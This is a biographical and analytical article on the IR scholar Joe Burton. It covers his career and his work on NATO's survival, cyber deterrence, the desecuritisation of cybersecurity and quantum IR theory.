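# Joe Burton: career and work on NATO, cyber security and artificial intelligence

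## Who is Joe Burton, and where has he worked?

Joe Burton is a British scholar of International Relations (IR), the study of how states and other actors deal with one another. He is Professor of International Security at Lancaster University in north-west England. He studies cyber conflict and emerging technologies that affect security, such as AI, drones, automation and quantum computing. His early research was on NATO, and his first book as sole author, *NATO's Durability in a Post-Cold War World* (2018), is about why the alliance outlasted the Soviet Union, which it was meant to deter.

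General readers are most likely to come across his name in the press. He writes for The Conversation, a website where academics explain their subjects to the public, and his articles there have covered North Korean hacking, the 2019 Christchurch terror attack and criminals who target tourists' data. In November 2015 he wrote a cover story on cyber warfare for the *New Zealand Listener*. He also speaks at policy conferences. European Forum Alpbach's *Joe Burton*, from one such conference in 2024, introduces him as an expert on cyber security who has advised ministers in two countries.

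### Otago and the puzzle of NATO

Burton took his first degree, in International Relations, at the University of Wales, Aberystwyth. His master's degree, in International Studies, and his doctorate are both from the University of Otago in New Zealand. He lists all three degrees, without years, on his Lancaster University profile, *Professor Joe Burton*. His profile at the Université libre de Bruxelles dates his doctoral thesis, *NATO after the Cold War*, to 2012, while the Otago archive dates it to 2013. The dates may differ because the thesis took time to reach the archive.

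The thesis dealt with the survival of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) after the Soviet Union collapsed. Twelve North American and European states founded NATO in 1949 to counter the threat they saw in the Soviet Union, and they agreed to treat an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. Over the next forty years they gave it a strong council, a secretary general and a military headquarters in Europe, and admitted Greece, Turkey, West Germany and Spain. After the Soviet collapse, Burton recounts, people in Europe and America began to argue over whether an institution built around deterring that threat still had a future.

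International relations scholars disagree about what should happen to an alliance that has lost its common enemy, and Burton's thesis compared three of their theories with NATO's history. Realists argue that because no government stands above states, each state must protect itself, so power and threat explain most of what states do. They therefore expect allies to drift apart once their common enemy is gone.

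In international relations theory, liberals focus on institutions and on what happens inside states. Governments might keep an alliance going because its committees and commands already work and would be expensive to rebuild, or because voters in democracies support it.

Constructivists argue that shared ideas and identities shape what states want and whom they fear. Officials in Washington worry far more about North Korea's nuclear warheads than about Britain's larger arsenal, and the number of warheads cannot explain why. A constructivist would expect NATO to last if its members had come to see themselves as one community. Burton judged liberalism the best guide of the three theories.

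### Politics, Wellington and Taipei

Burton has also worked in politics. He says he has been a ministerial adviser in New Zealand and the UK, a national campaign coordinator, a legislative assistant, a researcher and a political organiser. A ministerial adviser works in a minister's office on policy and the politics around it. Burton doesn't name the ministers or parties in his profiles, or give dates. The introduction to *Cyber Warfare*, a 2017 interview in Line of Defence Magazine, credits him with advising ministers in both countries, so he had done at least some of this work by then. It is unclear whether he did it before or after his doctorate.

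Burton's profiles also omit his first known academic post, listing the University of Waikato directly after his degrees. The Taiwan Fellowship's entry *Burton, Joe* shows that he was an assistant professor at Victoria University of Wellington when he won that award in 2015. His profiles don't include the date he arrived in Wellington. He had already published an article on small states and cyber security in 2013, with New Zealand as its case, so his turn from NATO to cyber security began within about a year of his thesis.

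The fellowship was a grant from Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Center for Chinese Studies' *2015 Taiwan Fellowship Candidates*, which names 104 people from 32 countries, lists him for four months. His topic was conflict and cooperation over cyber security in the Asia-Pacific, and in the same year he wrote a report for the ministry on regional cooperation. At about this time he also held a SUSI fellowship, a US State Department program that brings foreign academics to the United States to study the country. He went to New York and Washington, and described the fellowship on the US embassy's New Zealand blog in February 2015.

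### Waikato and the NATO centre in Tallinn

Burton moved to the University of Waikato, in Hamilton, sometime between the Taiwan award and the southern autumn of 2017. Line of Defence Magazine interviewed him that autumn, when he was a senior lecturer there in political science and public policy. He also belonged to the university's New Zealand Institute for Security and Crime Science. The magazine's editors thought him an unusual cyber security commentator because he came from international relations and politics and had no background in computing. He still approaches the subject from that perspective.

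In late 2017 he spent several months as a visiting researcher at the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, Estonia. The centre opened in 2008, a year after a wave of cyberattacks on Estonian institutions. It does research and training in the technology, law and strategy of cyber defence, but does not run NATO's networks or defend them from attacks. NATO countries pay for it, according to a news report on his visit, *Waikato Uni researcher travels to NATO's cybersecurity hub* (Barker, 2018).

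Burton went there to study how to deter cyberattacks, and his report was also to go to staff at NATO headquarters in Brussels. He told Barker that militaries can be "very closed bubbles" and that he saw part of his job as challenging their assumptions. He was therefore both a guest of NATO's research centre and something of a critic of military thinking. He has been in a similar position more than once since.

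### The Brussels fellowship

Burton then moved to the Université libre de Bruxelles on a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship. The European Commission gives these grants to researchers with a doctorate (or equivalent experience) to carry out their own projects, usually in a new country, as the scheme aims to encourage researchers to move across borders. A host university receives the money and employs the fellow. Burton's grant was worth €166,320 over two years, according to the copy of the Commission's data in Opendata, web and dolomites' *Strategic Cultures of Cyber Warfare*.

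The project, CYBERCULT, examined why Western states acquire offensive cyber capabilities, meaning the people, techniques and software used to disrupt, destroy or exploit computer systems. Burton joined REPI, a research group on international politics. *Why some countries develop offensive cyber capabilities*, published on CORDIS, the Commission's database of the research it funds, names REPI as the project's host. In Brussels, Burton also supervised eleven master's projects, lectured to EU officials through the European Security and Defence College and ran workshops for a Microsoft policy initiative.

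The project's final report, CORDIS's *Strategic Cultures of Cyber Warfare*, covers July 2019 to June 2021, but the host university's page, Université libre de Bruxelles' *Strategic Cultures of Cyber Warfare* (2020), gives an end date of 28 January 2022. If the project lasted two years, that end date implies a start in late January 2020, within a week of the day the university posted the page. Burton may therefore have started later than officially scheduled, but this is a guess, and the Commission's dates are the more formal record.

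He seems to have kept his New Zealand job throughout. In March 2021 the University of Waikato (2021) still described him as a senior lecturer there, and the South China Morning Post's *Joe Burton* author page, which includes an article from that September, gives the same title. The Waikato announcement was about the launch of CYDIPLO, a network Burton coordinates on cyber diplomacy, which here means negotiation between states over how they should behave online. The network began with three years of EU funding and 21 researchers at seven universities, including Waikato and Brussels.

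Much of the Brussels work relies on the idea of securitisation, developed by a group of international relations scholars known as the Copenhagen School. To securitise an issue is to present it as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. This works only if the audience accepts the claim. Suppose teenagers are making trouble in a town park. The council can debate lighting, a youth club and the cost of both. If the mayor instead announces that gangs are about to destroy the town, and enough residents believe it, cameras and a curfew may follow with hardly any debate. Desecuritisation means returning the issue to ordinary political debate.

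Burton had this worry about his own field before he went to Brussels. In the 2017 interview, he told Line of Defence Magazine that people overuse the term "cyber warfare" and that the resulting fear could be used to justify excessive controls on the internet.

### St Andrews, Nottingham and a visit to Bruges

The next two years are the hardest to reconstruct, because Burton's Lancaster profile lists permanent positions at the University of Nottingham and the University of St Andrews without dates. The best clue comes from UNU-CRIS, a United Nations University institute in Bruges that studies regional cooperation. He was a visiting research fellow there from 1 May to 30 June 2022, working on AI, human security and digital sovereignty. The institute's biography places him at St Andrews after the Brussels fellowship and does not mention Nottingham.

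Burton therefore probably worked at St Andrews before Nottingham. He would then have been at Nottingham for about a year at most, between the middle of 2022 and July 2023, when he joined Lancaster. This fits the order in which he lists the two, since that part of his profile runs from his latest job to his earliest.

The sources also differ on the St Andrews job. Burton calls it permanent, whereas UNU-CRIS lists him as an associate lecturer in the School of International Relations. British universities often use that title for junior or temporary teaching staff, and it would have been a step down from senior lecturer. But a job title is weak evidence of how long a contract lasts, so both descriptions could be right.

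### Lancaster and the National Cyber Force

Whatever his grade at St Andrews, Burton was a full professor by July 2023. Lancaster hired him under its Security and Protection Science programme, which it had announced in September 2022 (Invest in Lancashire, *£19m Lancaster University Cyber Investment Announced*, 2022). The university planned to spend £19 million, recruit 33 academics from different disciplines, 15 "professors in practice" and 10 support staff, and redevelop part of its campus as a quarter for data and cyber research.

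The British government had chosen Samlesbury, in Lancashire, as the headquarters of its National Cyber Force, a joint military and intelligence unit that carries out offensive operations online. Lancaster University, in the same county, said it was investing to support the force and the cyber organisations expected to grow around it. The vice-chancellor, Andy Schofield, also wanted research that went beyond technical fixes to the social, psychological, economic and political sides of cyber security, which gave an international relations scholar like Burton a role. Burton had just spent a two-year fellowship studying why Western states build offensive cyber capabilities, and he now works in a programme that his university set up partly to support one of them.

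At Lancaster he teaches cyber security, artificial intelligence, strategic studies and international security. He offers to supervise doctoral students on disinformation, NATO, AI and most forms of cyber conflict, from crime and terrorism to diplomacy. He has also taught government officials and military personnel, including courses at the New Zealand Defence Force's staff college and the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam. Since February 2024 he has led CYBER MALCULT, a three-year project on "malicious online security cultures". One of his four co-investigators is Simona Soare, with whom he had already edited a book on emerging technologies.

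### Funders and policy work

Burton lists five sources of research funding on his Lancaster University profile: the US State Department, Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the European Commission, the CCDCOE and NATO's Science for Peace and Security Programme, which pays for joint civilian research between NATO members and partner countries. All five belong to governments or are run jointly by them, and all have their own policies on the subjects he studies. Such funding is ordinary in security studies, where few others pay for research, and it is no evidence that a funder shaped his conclusions. It is still relevant when he writes about how well NATO has adapted or about Taiwan's part in regional cyber security.

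His policy work has been mostly in New Zealand and South-East Asia. In New Zealand he has taken part in developing policy with the foreign and defence ministries and the intelligence agencies. Abroad he has contributed to meetings linked to ASEAN, the bloc of South-East Asian states. These include the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue with outside powers, and an expert group on cyber security under the defence ministers of ASEAN and its partner countries.

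Burton has also joined "track 1.5" and "track 2" talks. Track 1 is official diplomacy. In track 1.5, officials meet academics and other outsiders. In track 2, participants attend in a private capacity, so they can try out ideas without committing any government to them. Burton does not describe what he argued for in any of these meetings, so his influence on them is hard to judge. He also gave public advice in the same period, telling Line of Defence Magazine in 2017 that New Zealand had missed a "golden opportunity" to put cyber security on the UN Security Council's agenda, and that it could appoint a cyber ambassador, as Australia had done.

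## How does he explain NATO's survival and its move into cyber defence?

Duffield (2012), in *Alliances*, counted about 263 defensive alliances between 1815 and 2003, which lasted 13.4 years on average. NATO was forty years old when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and many observers expected it to fade along with the Soviet threat. Instead, it fought for the first time, in Bosnia, and then admitted most of the Soviet Union's former allies. It grew from sixteen members at the end of the Cold War to thirty by 2020.

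Realism supported the observers' view. In its simplest form, balance-of-power theory, states ally because another state is too strong for them to face alone. Stephen Walt, an American realist, argued that states ally against threats, which depend not only on a state's power but also on how near it is, how well armed it is for attack and how hostile it seems. That explains why France and West Germany sided with the United States against the Soviet Union, which was weaker but closer.

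### The Otago thesis

Burton's doctoral thesis follows NATO through Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan before turning to the three theories. Part of his case for liberalism is that governments had to maintain their voters' support for the alliance, and its democratic values gave them a firm basis for doing so when new problems arose. Duffield gives general reasons why democracies might make durable allies: public preferences change slowly, elections replace leaders without upheaval, and governments write their commitments into domestic law, which makes it harder for their successors to abandon them.

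Burton also attributes NATO's survival to how it makes decisions and runs operations. The alliance decides by consensus, so members cannot outvote one another. This can be slow, but it means that every government has accepted what NATO does. NATO also has an integrated military command, a standing set of headquarters where officers from many countries plan and run operations together. A government that wanted to act in Kosovo therefore did not have to assemble a multinational staff from scratch. Burton calls such assets invaluable in all three conflicts, and adds that multinational responses mattered more as security problems became more global.

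McCalla, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had already reached a similar view. McCalla accepts that organisations try hard to survive, but argues that NATO lasts only as long as its members want it to. McCalla therefore attributes its survival to the members' wider relationship, which spans many issues and levels of government.

A study of one alliance that survived can only partly separate these causes. The Warsaw Pact, NATO's Soviet-led rival, also had a joint command, but its members dissolved it in 1991, so a shared headquarters cannot be enough by itself for an alliance to survive. This arguably supports Burton's explanation, because the Pact lacked the democratic consent he emphasises. But a realist could reply that Moscow had held the Pact together by force, and that it ended when Moscow stopped doing so.

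### What realists and constructivists answer

Realists predicted that NATO would not last, and some have since tried to explain why it did. According to *Enduring without an Enemy*, an article on NATO's "realist foundation", its members now stay because each side gets something it wants. The United States wants European partners to lend legitimacy to its operations abroad, several European states want the means to send forces overseas, and NATO is a convenient place to negotiate. If so, the alliance could last without a common enemy, though its members might not get along very well.

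According to *NATO's new design*, a later doctoral thesis on the same puzzle, constructivists say that NATO persisted because it transformed itself, with its identity as a community of democracies at the centre of the change. This position is hard to distinguish from Burton's, because he counts the commitment to democracy as evidence for liberalism, while a constructivist would count it as evidence of a shared identity. Separating the two would require knowing whether governments backed NATO because voters and institutions rewarded them for it, or because belonging had become part of how they saw their countries. Burton's material on public opinion and military commands fits the first explanation better but does not rule out the second.

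Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped to found NATO, so shared democracy cannot fully explain what held the early alliance together. This weakens Burton's argument less than it might seem, because he is explaining the years after 1989, when Portugal had been a democracy for more than a decade.

Yuki Abe's objection in *Norm Dilemmas in Humanitarian Intervention*, a book about Bosnia and NATO, is harder to answer. Abe accepts that institutions can explain why members would keep an alliance they had already paid for, but argues that they do not explain why the members developed it further.

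### From the thesis to the book

The five chapters of Burton's 2018 book, *NATO's Durability in a Post-Cold War World*, cover enlargement, the lessons of Bosnia and Kosovo, the transatlantic rift after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the war in Afghanistan, and Libya, Ukraine and the rise of Islamic State. Much of the last chapter concerns events after he had finished the thesis. The bigger change from the thesis, which set three theories against one another, is that the book is a historical narrative with a two-page appendix on method and theory. Burton argues that a series of crises and decisions, starting with the Gulf War of 1990–91, kept giving the members reasons to keep NATO.

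In a short 2020 piece, *Revisiting NATO Enlargement*, Burton reviewed an article by the historian M. E. Sarotte on how the Clinton administration decided to expand the alliance. He praised the article but thought it covered too short a period. Sarotte treats the Gulf War as a distraction from Europe. Burton answers that the campaign relied on NATO's bases and infrastructure, and so may have confirmed for Washington that the alliance was still useful. In Bosnia, UN peacekeepers could not cope with the violence, and negotiations sponsored by the UN and the European Union failed. NATO air strikes then led to the Dayton peace accords of 1995. In Burton's reading, Clinton concluded that NATO was the institution to use for wars inside states, and Kosovo and Afghanistan followed that precedent.

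The review also contains an answer to Abe. Burton points out that Clinton wanted the votes of Polish, Hungarian and Czech Americans in the 1996 election, and American arms companies lobbied for enlargement because new members would need new equipment. These are reasons to enlarge an alliance, and they come from domestic politics, the part of liberalism he relied on most in his thesis.

But in the same review, Burton gives realism more credit than he does in the thesis. Sarotte's newly declassified documents include a 1993 message in which Lech Wałęsa, Poland's president, told Clinton "We are all afraid of Russia". Some of Clinton's own officials privately favoured expansion to contain Russia. Burton accepts this as new evidence of a realist case for expansion alongside the public talk of a Europe "whole and free". For Poland, at least, the old threat remained, and Walt's theory would predict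 what the Poles did.

Reviewers liked the narrative approach. The *International Journal on World Peace* reviewer thought it brought out the influence of individuals and of historical memory, and the *New Zealand International Review* reviewer called the book "excellent and timely". H-Net's reviewer noted that it explores both liberal and realist narratives about NATO's wars. These comments appear on the publisher's page for Burton's book, and publishers select praise, so they are a poor guide to its faults. One difficulty with the approach is that if crisis after crisis confirms that NATO is useful, it is hard to say what sort of crisis would have counted against the argument.

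### Cyber defence joins the story

Burton had extended this account to computer networks before the book came out. In *NATO's cyber defence* (2015), he argues that the alliance's response to cyberattacks grew out of its earlier adaptation, first to the new security environment of the 1990s and then to terrorism after 2001. Attacks by states, and by hackers working for them, pushed the policy further. By the time cyberattacks became a serious problem, NATO had already spent more than a decade learning to deal with dangers other than a Soviet invasion.

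He also found considerable unity among the members on the main cyber issues, despite recent rows over surveillance. Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying, including on allies, had begun two years earlier. He judged NATO relatively well placed to respond because it was a multilateral organisation with strong institutions. Here he applied the conclusion of his thesis to a new subject.

Burton's next major work on the subject was *System, alliance, domain* (Burton and Stevens, 2022), written with Tim Stevens, who works on global security at King's College London. They ask whether NATO makes cyberspace more or less stable. They start from the "stability-instability paradox", the idea that when nuclear powers balance each other, low-level conflict between them becomes more likely because neither side expects it to end in all-out war. Much of that conflict now takes place online.

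The chapter appears in *Cyberspace and Instability* (2023), whose editors, Chesney, Shires and Smeets, complain that governments praise "stability" without defining it. Burton and Stevens address this by distinguishing three frames for the term.

**System stability** is about relations between NATO and rival powers. Allies pool their strength, which makes attacking any of them riskier, and they have agreed that a cyberattack could in some conditions trigger Article 5, the collective defence clause. Yet hostile cyber operations have continued. Since 2016 NATO has treated cyberspace as a domain of military operations, like land or sea, and has made arrangements for members to contribute their own offensive cyber capabilities to its missions. Russia and China cite such steps as proof that the West is militarising the internet. Burton and Stevens partly agree, because they think naming cyberspace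 a domain has added to its securitisation, which may harm stability.

The chapter's evidence is most concrete on **intra-alliance stability**, meaning relations among the members. In 2018 President Trump, standing beside Vladimir Putin, questioned his own intelligence agencies' assessment of the Russian threat. Allies disagreed over whether to let the Chinese company Huawei into their 5G phone networks. In 2016 American operators attacked Islamic State's systems inside German networks without consulting the German authorities. Burton and Stevens weigh these strains against NATO's joint exercises, its training and the Cyber Defence Pledge of 2016, in which each member promised to strengthen its own defences. The pledge eases resentment of allies who contribute little. Burton and Stevens also observe that Russian attempts to divide the allies have tended to unite them.

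**Domain stability** concerns cyberspace itself, including the shared standards, networks and habits that keep the internet working for everyone. NATO is weakest here because it does not own the digital infrastructure it depends on, it has no legal enforcement powers, and companies and civilian bodies do most of the work. It can share intelligence about threats, cooperate with the EU and encourage good conduct. Burton and Stevens found almost no earlier research on what an alliance could do for a domain like this, one reason they call for a "reboot" of alliance theory.

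They judge NATO's record to be mixed. They also argue, much as the thesis does, that the frames depend on each other and that agreement inside the alliance has to come first, since a divided NATO cannot do much for anyone else. They admit that the effects of NATO's training programmes are difficult to quantify and that there is no public information on what the Pledge has achieved. The favourable half of their assessment is therefore less secure, because it rests mostly on plausible inference, whereas the alliance's quarrels are documented.

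These disputes don't necessarily mean that Burton was wrong about the "considerable unity" of 2015. Several came later, and they were mainly about offensive operations and Chinese equipment, not about whether to defend NATO's own networks.

An article in NATO's own magazine used the same three frames after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine (NATO, 2023). It described the alliance as more stable internally than it had been in many years, largely because of solidarity over the war, and recommended working more closely with technology companies, which had helped to keep Ukraine online. Trump's re-election has since tested that optimism. It also bears on Burton and Stevens's argument, because they had named constant American leadership as a main reason for NATO's durability. *The Atlantic Alliance*, a recent article, argues that fears for NATO are excessive. It cites European rearmament,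 a growing European arms industry that also serves American interests, and larger European purchases of American weapons, all reasons a realist would accept.

### "Quantum Alliance?"

Burton's latest work on NATO takes its vocabulary from physics. In *Quantum Alliance* (2026), Burton contends that NATO's past, present and future cyber policies are inseparable, and form a continuum in policy, in ideas and in the way people think. He also ties the alliance's birth to quantum science, nuclear fusion and early computing. (The atomic bombs of 1949 worked by fission, and the first full test of a fusion weapon came three years after NATO's founding.)

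The vocabulary comes from quantum IR theory. Its leading advocates, Der Derian and Wendt, propose in *Quantizing international relations* (2020) that quantum theory and quantum technology both have profound implications for international relations. In physics, a particle in superposition has no single definite state until someone measures it, and its description combines several possible results. Entangled particles share one state, so measurements on them match in ways that describing each particle separately cannot explain.

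In politics, the idea of entanglement is supposed to correct the habit of treating states as separate objects. The University of Sydney's *International Relations goes quantum* (2020) gives the example of a single tweet that sets off protests around the world. Superposition is supposed to help explain what seems to be two incompatible things at once. NATO's offensive cyber plans, which reassure allies and alarm Moscow, might be an example.

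Critics ask whether this is physics or metaphor. Alexander Wendt means it literally, and suggests that human minds are quantum systems. But quantum states are fragile. Engineers keep many quantum computers colder than outer space so that contact with their surroundings doesn't destroy these states, and a brain is warm and wet. *Entangling the social*, a critique of Wendt's book on the subject, adds that the quantum effects biologists are now studying have limited application to brains. *Quantum tunneling to the Pacific* (2025) is harsher, attributing several misconceptions about physics to Wendt and objecting that the programme has no criteria for telling success from failure.

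In *Why IR scholars should care about quantum theory, part I*, Wendt replies to critics, arguing that they put the burden of proof in the wrong place because the classical assumptions behind ordinary social science have failed crucial tests. In *Why IR scholars should care about quantum theory, part II*, he counts more than sixty criticisms in a single symposium and dismisses many as off-hand. In *Quantum International Relations*, a sympathetic 2025 E-IR review of Der Derian and Wendt's later book, Chengxin Pan finds bold insights but suspects that its complexity will limit its impact to people who already agree.

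Burton can avoid the argument about brains if he is using the terms as metaphors, but he would then face the objection that they restate what scholars could already say. Feminist and poststructuralist writers on international relations were arguing decades ago that relationships shape states from the start. People can also worry about quantum technology without quantum IR theory. NATO warns in its quantum strategy that new sensors, computers and navigation systems could weaken its ability to deter and defend, and this warning doesn't depend on any claim about quantum minds.

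It is also hard to see what entanglement would add to the idea of a continuum between past and present, because Burton had already made such points in ordinary language. As early as 2015 he traced NATO's cyber policy to its experience in the 1990s, and in 2020 he agreed with Sarotte that enlargement was partly a result of "historical inertia".

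## What has he argued about cyber conflict, and with whom?

Burton's work on cyber conflict began with New Zealand, which is not a NATO member. In *Small states and cyber security* (2013), he asks whether small countries face different problems online from large ones. He takes three models of small-state security from existing research and applies them to New Zealand. In these models, a small state can ally with a stronger power, work through international institutions, or promote norms, meaning shared expectations about how states should behave.

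The trade-offs are clearest in a later chapter, *New Zealand's Foreign and Security Policy in Antarctica*, where he reuses these models. The ANZUS treaty of 1951 promised New Zealand American protection. But a strong ally can draw a small one into its wars, and Burton suggests Vietnam as an example. It can also limit a small state's independence. When New Zealand adopted an anti-nuclear policy in the 1980s, the United States suspended its alliance commitment. States need less power to promote norms, and small Scandinavian states were prominent in the campaigns to ban landmines and cluster munitions.

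In 2013 Burton found that all three models faced problems in cyberspace. Rivalry between the United States, Russia and China was holding back both institutional cooperation and new norms, and military alliances were struggling to adapt collective defence to cyberattacks. He also found that distance was protecting New Zealand less than before, and that its government was struggling to balance security against privacy. By 2015 he was more hopeful about NATO.

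New Zealand's government now agrees with him about distance. *New Zealand's Cyber Security Strategy* (2026), from the prime minister's department (DPMC), says the old sense of protection from global threats no longer holds. The evidence on alliances is mixed. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Cybersecurity gap also an opportunity*, allies give New Zealand early warnings and advanced defensive tools but also make it a target, because China can probe Western defences there without striking Washington or London. *Sheltering from cyber insecurity?*, a thesis comparing New Zealand with Singapore, gives a more positive account of what larger powers, international arrangements and norms offer the two countries.

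Ruohonen (2020), in *Do Cyber Capabilities and Cyber Power Incentivize International Cooperation?*, tested whether small states are especially keen to cooperate. Across 29 countries, being small had almost no correlation with signing cyber agreements (0.04) or supporting norms (−0.06). But Ruohonen judged only five of the countries to be small, and New Zealand was not among them. The test also measures how much small states cooperate, whereas Burton mainly asked what hinders their cooperation.

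### A treaty and a theory of deterrence

In June 2017, a few weeks after the WannaCry ransomware spread to more than 150 countries, Burton proposed a United Nations treaty on cyberspace. His policy brief, *New Zealand's Agenda at the UN and Other International Organisations* (2017), urges New Zealand to lead the campaign for it. The treaty would ban malicious software as a weapon in war and peace, and require signatories to help bring major attackers to justice. It would also outlaw cyber espionage and mass internet surveillance, by governments or companies.

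Burton admits that the obstacles are serious. The United States and Europe were wary of a UN role, while Russia and China wanted more state control over online content. Any agreement might soon be out of date. Verification is harder than with nuclear weapons because malicious software is easy to hide. He answers that a treaty is worth wanting because every country is vulnerable, and that earlier agreements, such as the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, provide a foundation, but this doesn't explain how inspectors would find hidden software.

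The ban on espionage seems the least realistic part. New Zealand belongs to Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, so proposing a ban would mean asking its closest partners to give up much of what they do together. Burton later took a different view, writing with Clare Lain in 2020 that it was unreasonable to expect intelligence agencies to stop intruding on their adversaries' networks. In *Cyber security*, the foreign ministry (MFAT) describes a more modest programme of talks on norms, "rules of the road" and cooperative measures.

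He next proposed deterrence, which does not require rivals to sign an agreement. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019) defines deterrence as convincing someone that an action will harm them more than it benefits them. A defender can threaten punishment or make the attack unlikely to succeed. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on punishment, which is difficult to apply to computer networks. The victim may not know who attacked, or may be unable to prove it without revealing its sources. Most intrusions are too minor to justify military force. A state that demonstrates a cyber weapon also helps its opponent fix the flaw the weapon exploits.

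In *Cyber Deterrence* (2018), written for the NATO centre in Tallinn, Burton argues that deterrence can work only if governments stop treating it as a narrowly military matter. He says they should fit their response to the opponent and combine political, social, economic, legal and technical measures. His main example is Russia's interference in the 2016 American election. A government facing a similar campaign might prosecute the hackers, sanction the people who paid them and keep paper records of votes. These measures seem more useful than threatening a retaliatory cyberattack on Russia.

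Some specialists have given up on cyber deterrence. James Van de Velde, of the National Defense University in Washington, titled a 2023 article *Cyber Deterrence Is Dead! Long Live "Integrated Deterrence"!* A paper from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, found that cyber attacks between 2000 and 2016 neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them. This weakens Burton's argument less than the case for retaliation in kind, since he wanted a much wider set of responses. His broad definition is a bigger problem. If sanctions, prosecutions and better software all count as deterrence, so does nearly every sensible security policy, and it becomes hard to say when deterrence has failed.

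### CYBERCULT and the question of culture

In the Brussels project, CYBERCULT, Burton asked why Western states want offensive cyber capabilities. The obvious reasons are material: the tools are useful, they may be cheaper than the alternatives, and rivals already have them. He wanted to know how much is also explained by "strategic culture", the inherited beliefs and habits that shape how a country or organisation thinks about using force. Two states with equal budgets and equally good engineers might still choose differently if one has a tradition of striking first and the other distrusts military power.

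According to CORDIS, Burton originally planned to survey policymakers and practitioners in the United States, Israel, France, Germany, Britain, Estonia, Japan and New Zealand, then compare three of these countries in depth, with twenty interviews in each. In the final report, also on CORDIS, he says that he ran the survey online, conducted interviews and covered the EU and NATO as well, but he doesn't say how many people took part.

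The three countries also changed. The plan and the Université libre de Bruxelles project page name the United States, Israel and France, but the final report replaces France with Germany without explanation. This could affect the results, because France had published a doctrine for offensive cyber operations in 2019 and Germany was more hesitant about them.

The findings in the final report are fairly general. Burton produced a typology of offensive capabilities that draws on several disciplines, and found that different professional communities see cyber conflict differently. He also traced today's policies to the uncertainty after the Cold War and to the war on terror. These findings are plausible, but they don't answer one of the project's three research questions, which was whether culture matters more than costs and effects. A survey can record what officials think of these weapons,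 but it is less able to show why a government bought them, especially when so much of the evidence is secret.

The project plan included a journal article, a book, three policy briefs and two working papers. CORDIS lists two journal articles and three book chapters, one of them written with Simona Soare, but not the book, which was to contain the three-country comparison. The project's best-developed arguments are therefore in the two articles, both mainly about securitisation, the presentation of an issue as a threat to survival.

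### Desecuritising cybersecurity, with Clare Lain

Lain was Britain's senior representative at the Tallinn centre when Burton visited, and was responsible there for delivering NATO's doctrine for cyberspace operations. In their joint article, Lain and Burton criticise how much control soldiers and spies have over the subject.

Burton and Lain (2020), in *Desecuritising cybersecurity*, argue that governments reached for Cold War ideas when they began to worry about the internet, and that those early choices were hard to reverse. Intelligence agencies classified too much information about threats, relations with companies stayed tense, and officials underestimated the harm to ordinary life. As an alternative, they propose "societal security", a Copenhagen School term for a society's ability to keep its essential character under threat. The cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 followed a dispute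 over a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, which divided the Russian-speaking minority from other Estonians. Estonian leaders described the attacks in military terms, as a "blockade", but Burton and Lain see a dispute about identity that the attacks made worse.

They use four episodes to explain how the military approach took hold. During the Kosovo war of 1999, Serbian hackers put NATO's public affairs website out of action for several days, and Chinese hackers defaced American government sites after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. These attacks did no major damage, but they encouraged armed forces to build up cyber capabilities. The next episode was the Millennium Bug, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would fail in 2000. Governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and Britain put troops on standby. After the attacks of 11 September 2001,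 American officials warned of large-scale cyberterrorism. It never came, partly because terrorists lacked the skills and hacking looks less horrifying than a bomb.

The last episode is WannaCry, which used a Windows flaw that America's National Security Agency (NSA) had kept secret until someone leaked the tool that exploited it. The attackers collected about $150,000 in ransom and did damage that one estimate put at $4 billion, with British hospitals among the victims. A lone malware analyst found the "kill switch" that stopped it. Burton and Lain argue that the earlier episodes led to this, with a security agency putting its own operations ahead of everyone else's safety.

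Two of these cases are weaker than they look. Burton and Lain call the Millennium Bug a "damp squib", but programmers had spent years repairing the systems at risk, and a successful repair looks much like a false alarm afterwards. On WannaCry, they write that Microsoft could have released patches if the NSA had told it about the flaw. Microsoft did release a patch in March 2017, two months before the outbreak, for the versions of Windows it still supported. Many victims had not installed it, and others were running older versions. The NSA bears some blame for keeping the flaw secret for so long, but so do the hospitals and companies that neglected their computers. Their neglect is a good reason to give such organisations more money and help, but it makes it harder to argue for giving them more responsibility.

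Burton and Lain consider the Copenhagen School's three routes to desecuritisation. The first is never to describe the issue as one of security. They think it is too late for that, though officials and journalists could still tone down their language. The second is to avoid defensive measures that look like preparations for attack, since these prompt rivals to arm themselves. The third is to return the subject to ordinary politics, for which they suggest a bigger role for the police, better sharing of information between sectors such as energy and finance, and plans for keeping services going when networks fail, including paper ballots for elections.

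They want the armed forces to remain involved, but to "stay in lane" and coordinate rather than lead. They concede that society may not be organised enough to take over, that companies are reluctant to accept the cost or the liability, and that civilian bodies could end up copying the agencies' surveillance. The article makes a good case that military agencies have handled parts of the problem badly, but has much less evidence that anyone else would do better.

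Burton and Lain also want governments to respond to the real impact of cyberattacks, not the expected one. They note that Covid-19 had by then killed over a million people, while cyberattacks appeared to have killed one. But by the same reasoning, governments in 2019 should have worried less about pandemics. Past harm is a poor guide to rare disasters, so governments can hardly avoid giving some thought to what might happen.

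### From cyberwar to cyber peace, with George Christou

Burton went further the next year in *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber War and Cyber Peace* (Burton and Christou, 2021), written with George Christou of the University of Warwick. They accept that states carry out hostile operations online, and cite a count of around sixty states with military or intelligence cyber units, 29 of which had declared offensive capabilities. They criticise the way people talk about these operations. Thomas Rid, a security scholar, had argued in 2012 that no cyberattack had been political, lethal and instrumental (a means to an end) at once, as war is, and that most were closer to spying, sabotage or subversion.

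Burton and Christou argue that the story survives because it is useful. Frightening headlines attract readers, and armed forces gain new roles and budgets. The two include their own discipline in the charge, since fear helps academics justify research funding and get into the media. They would prefer precise words such as "intrusion" or "exploitation" for most of what people call attacks, but they still use "cyber-attacks" throughout the article. In his 2017 brief, Burton had also written that the internet itself "could be under threat", which is close to the language he later criticised.

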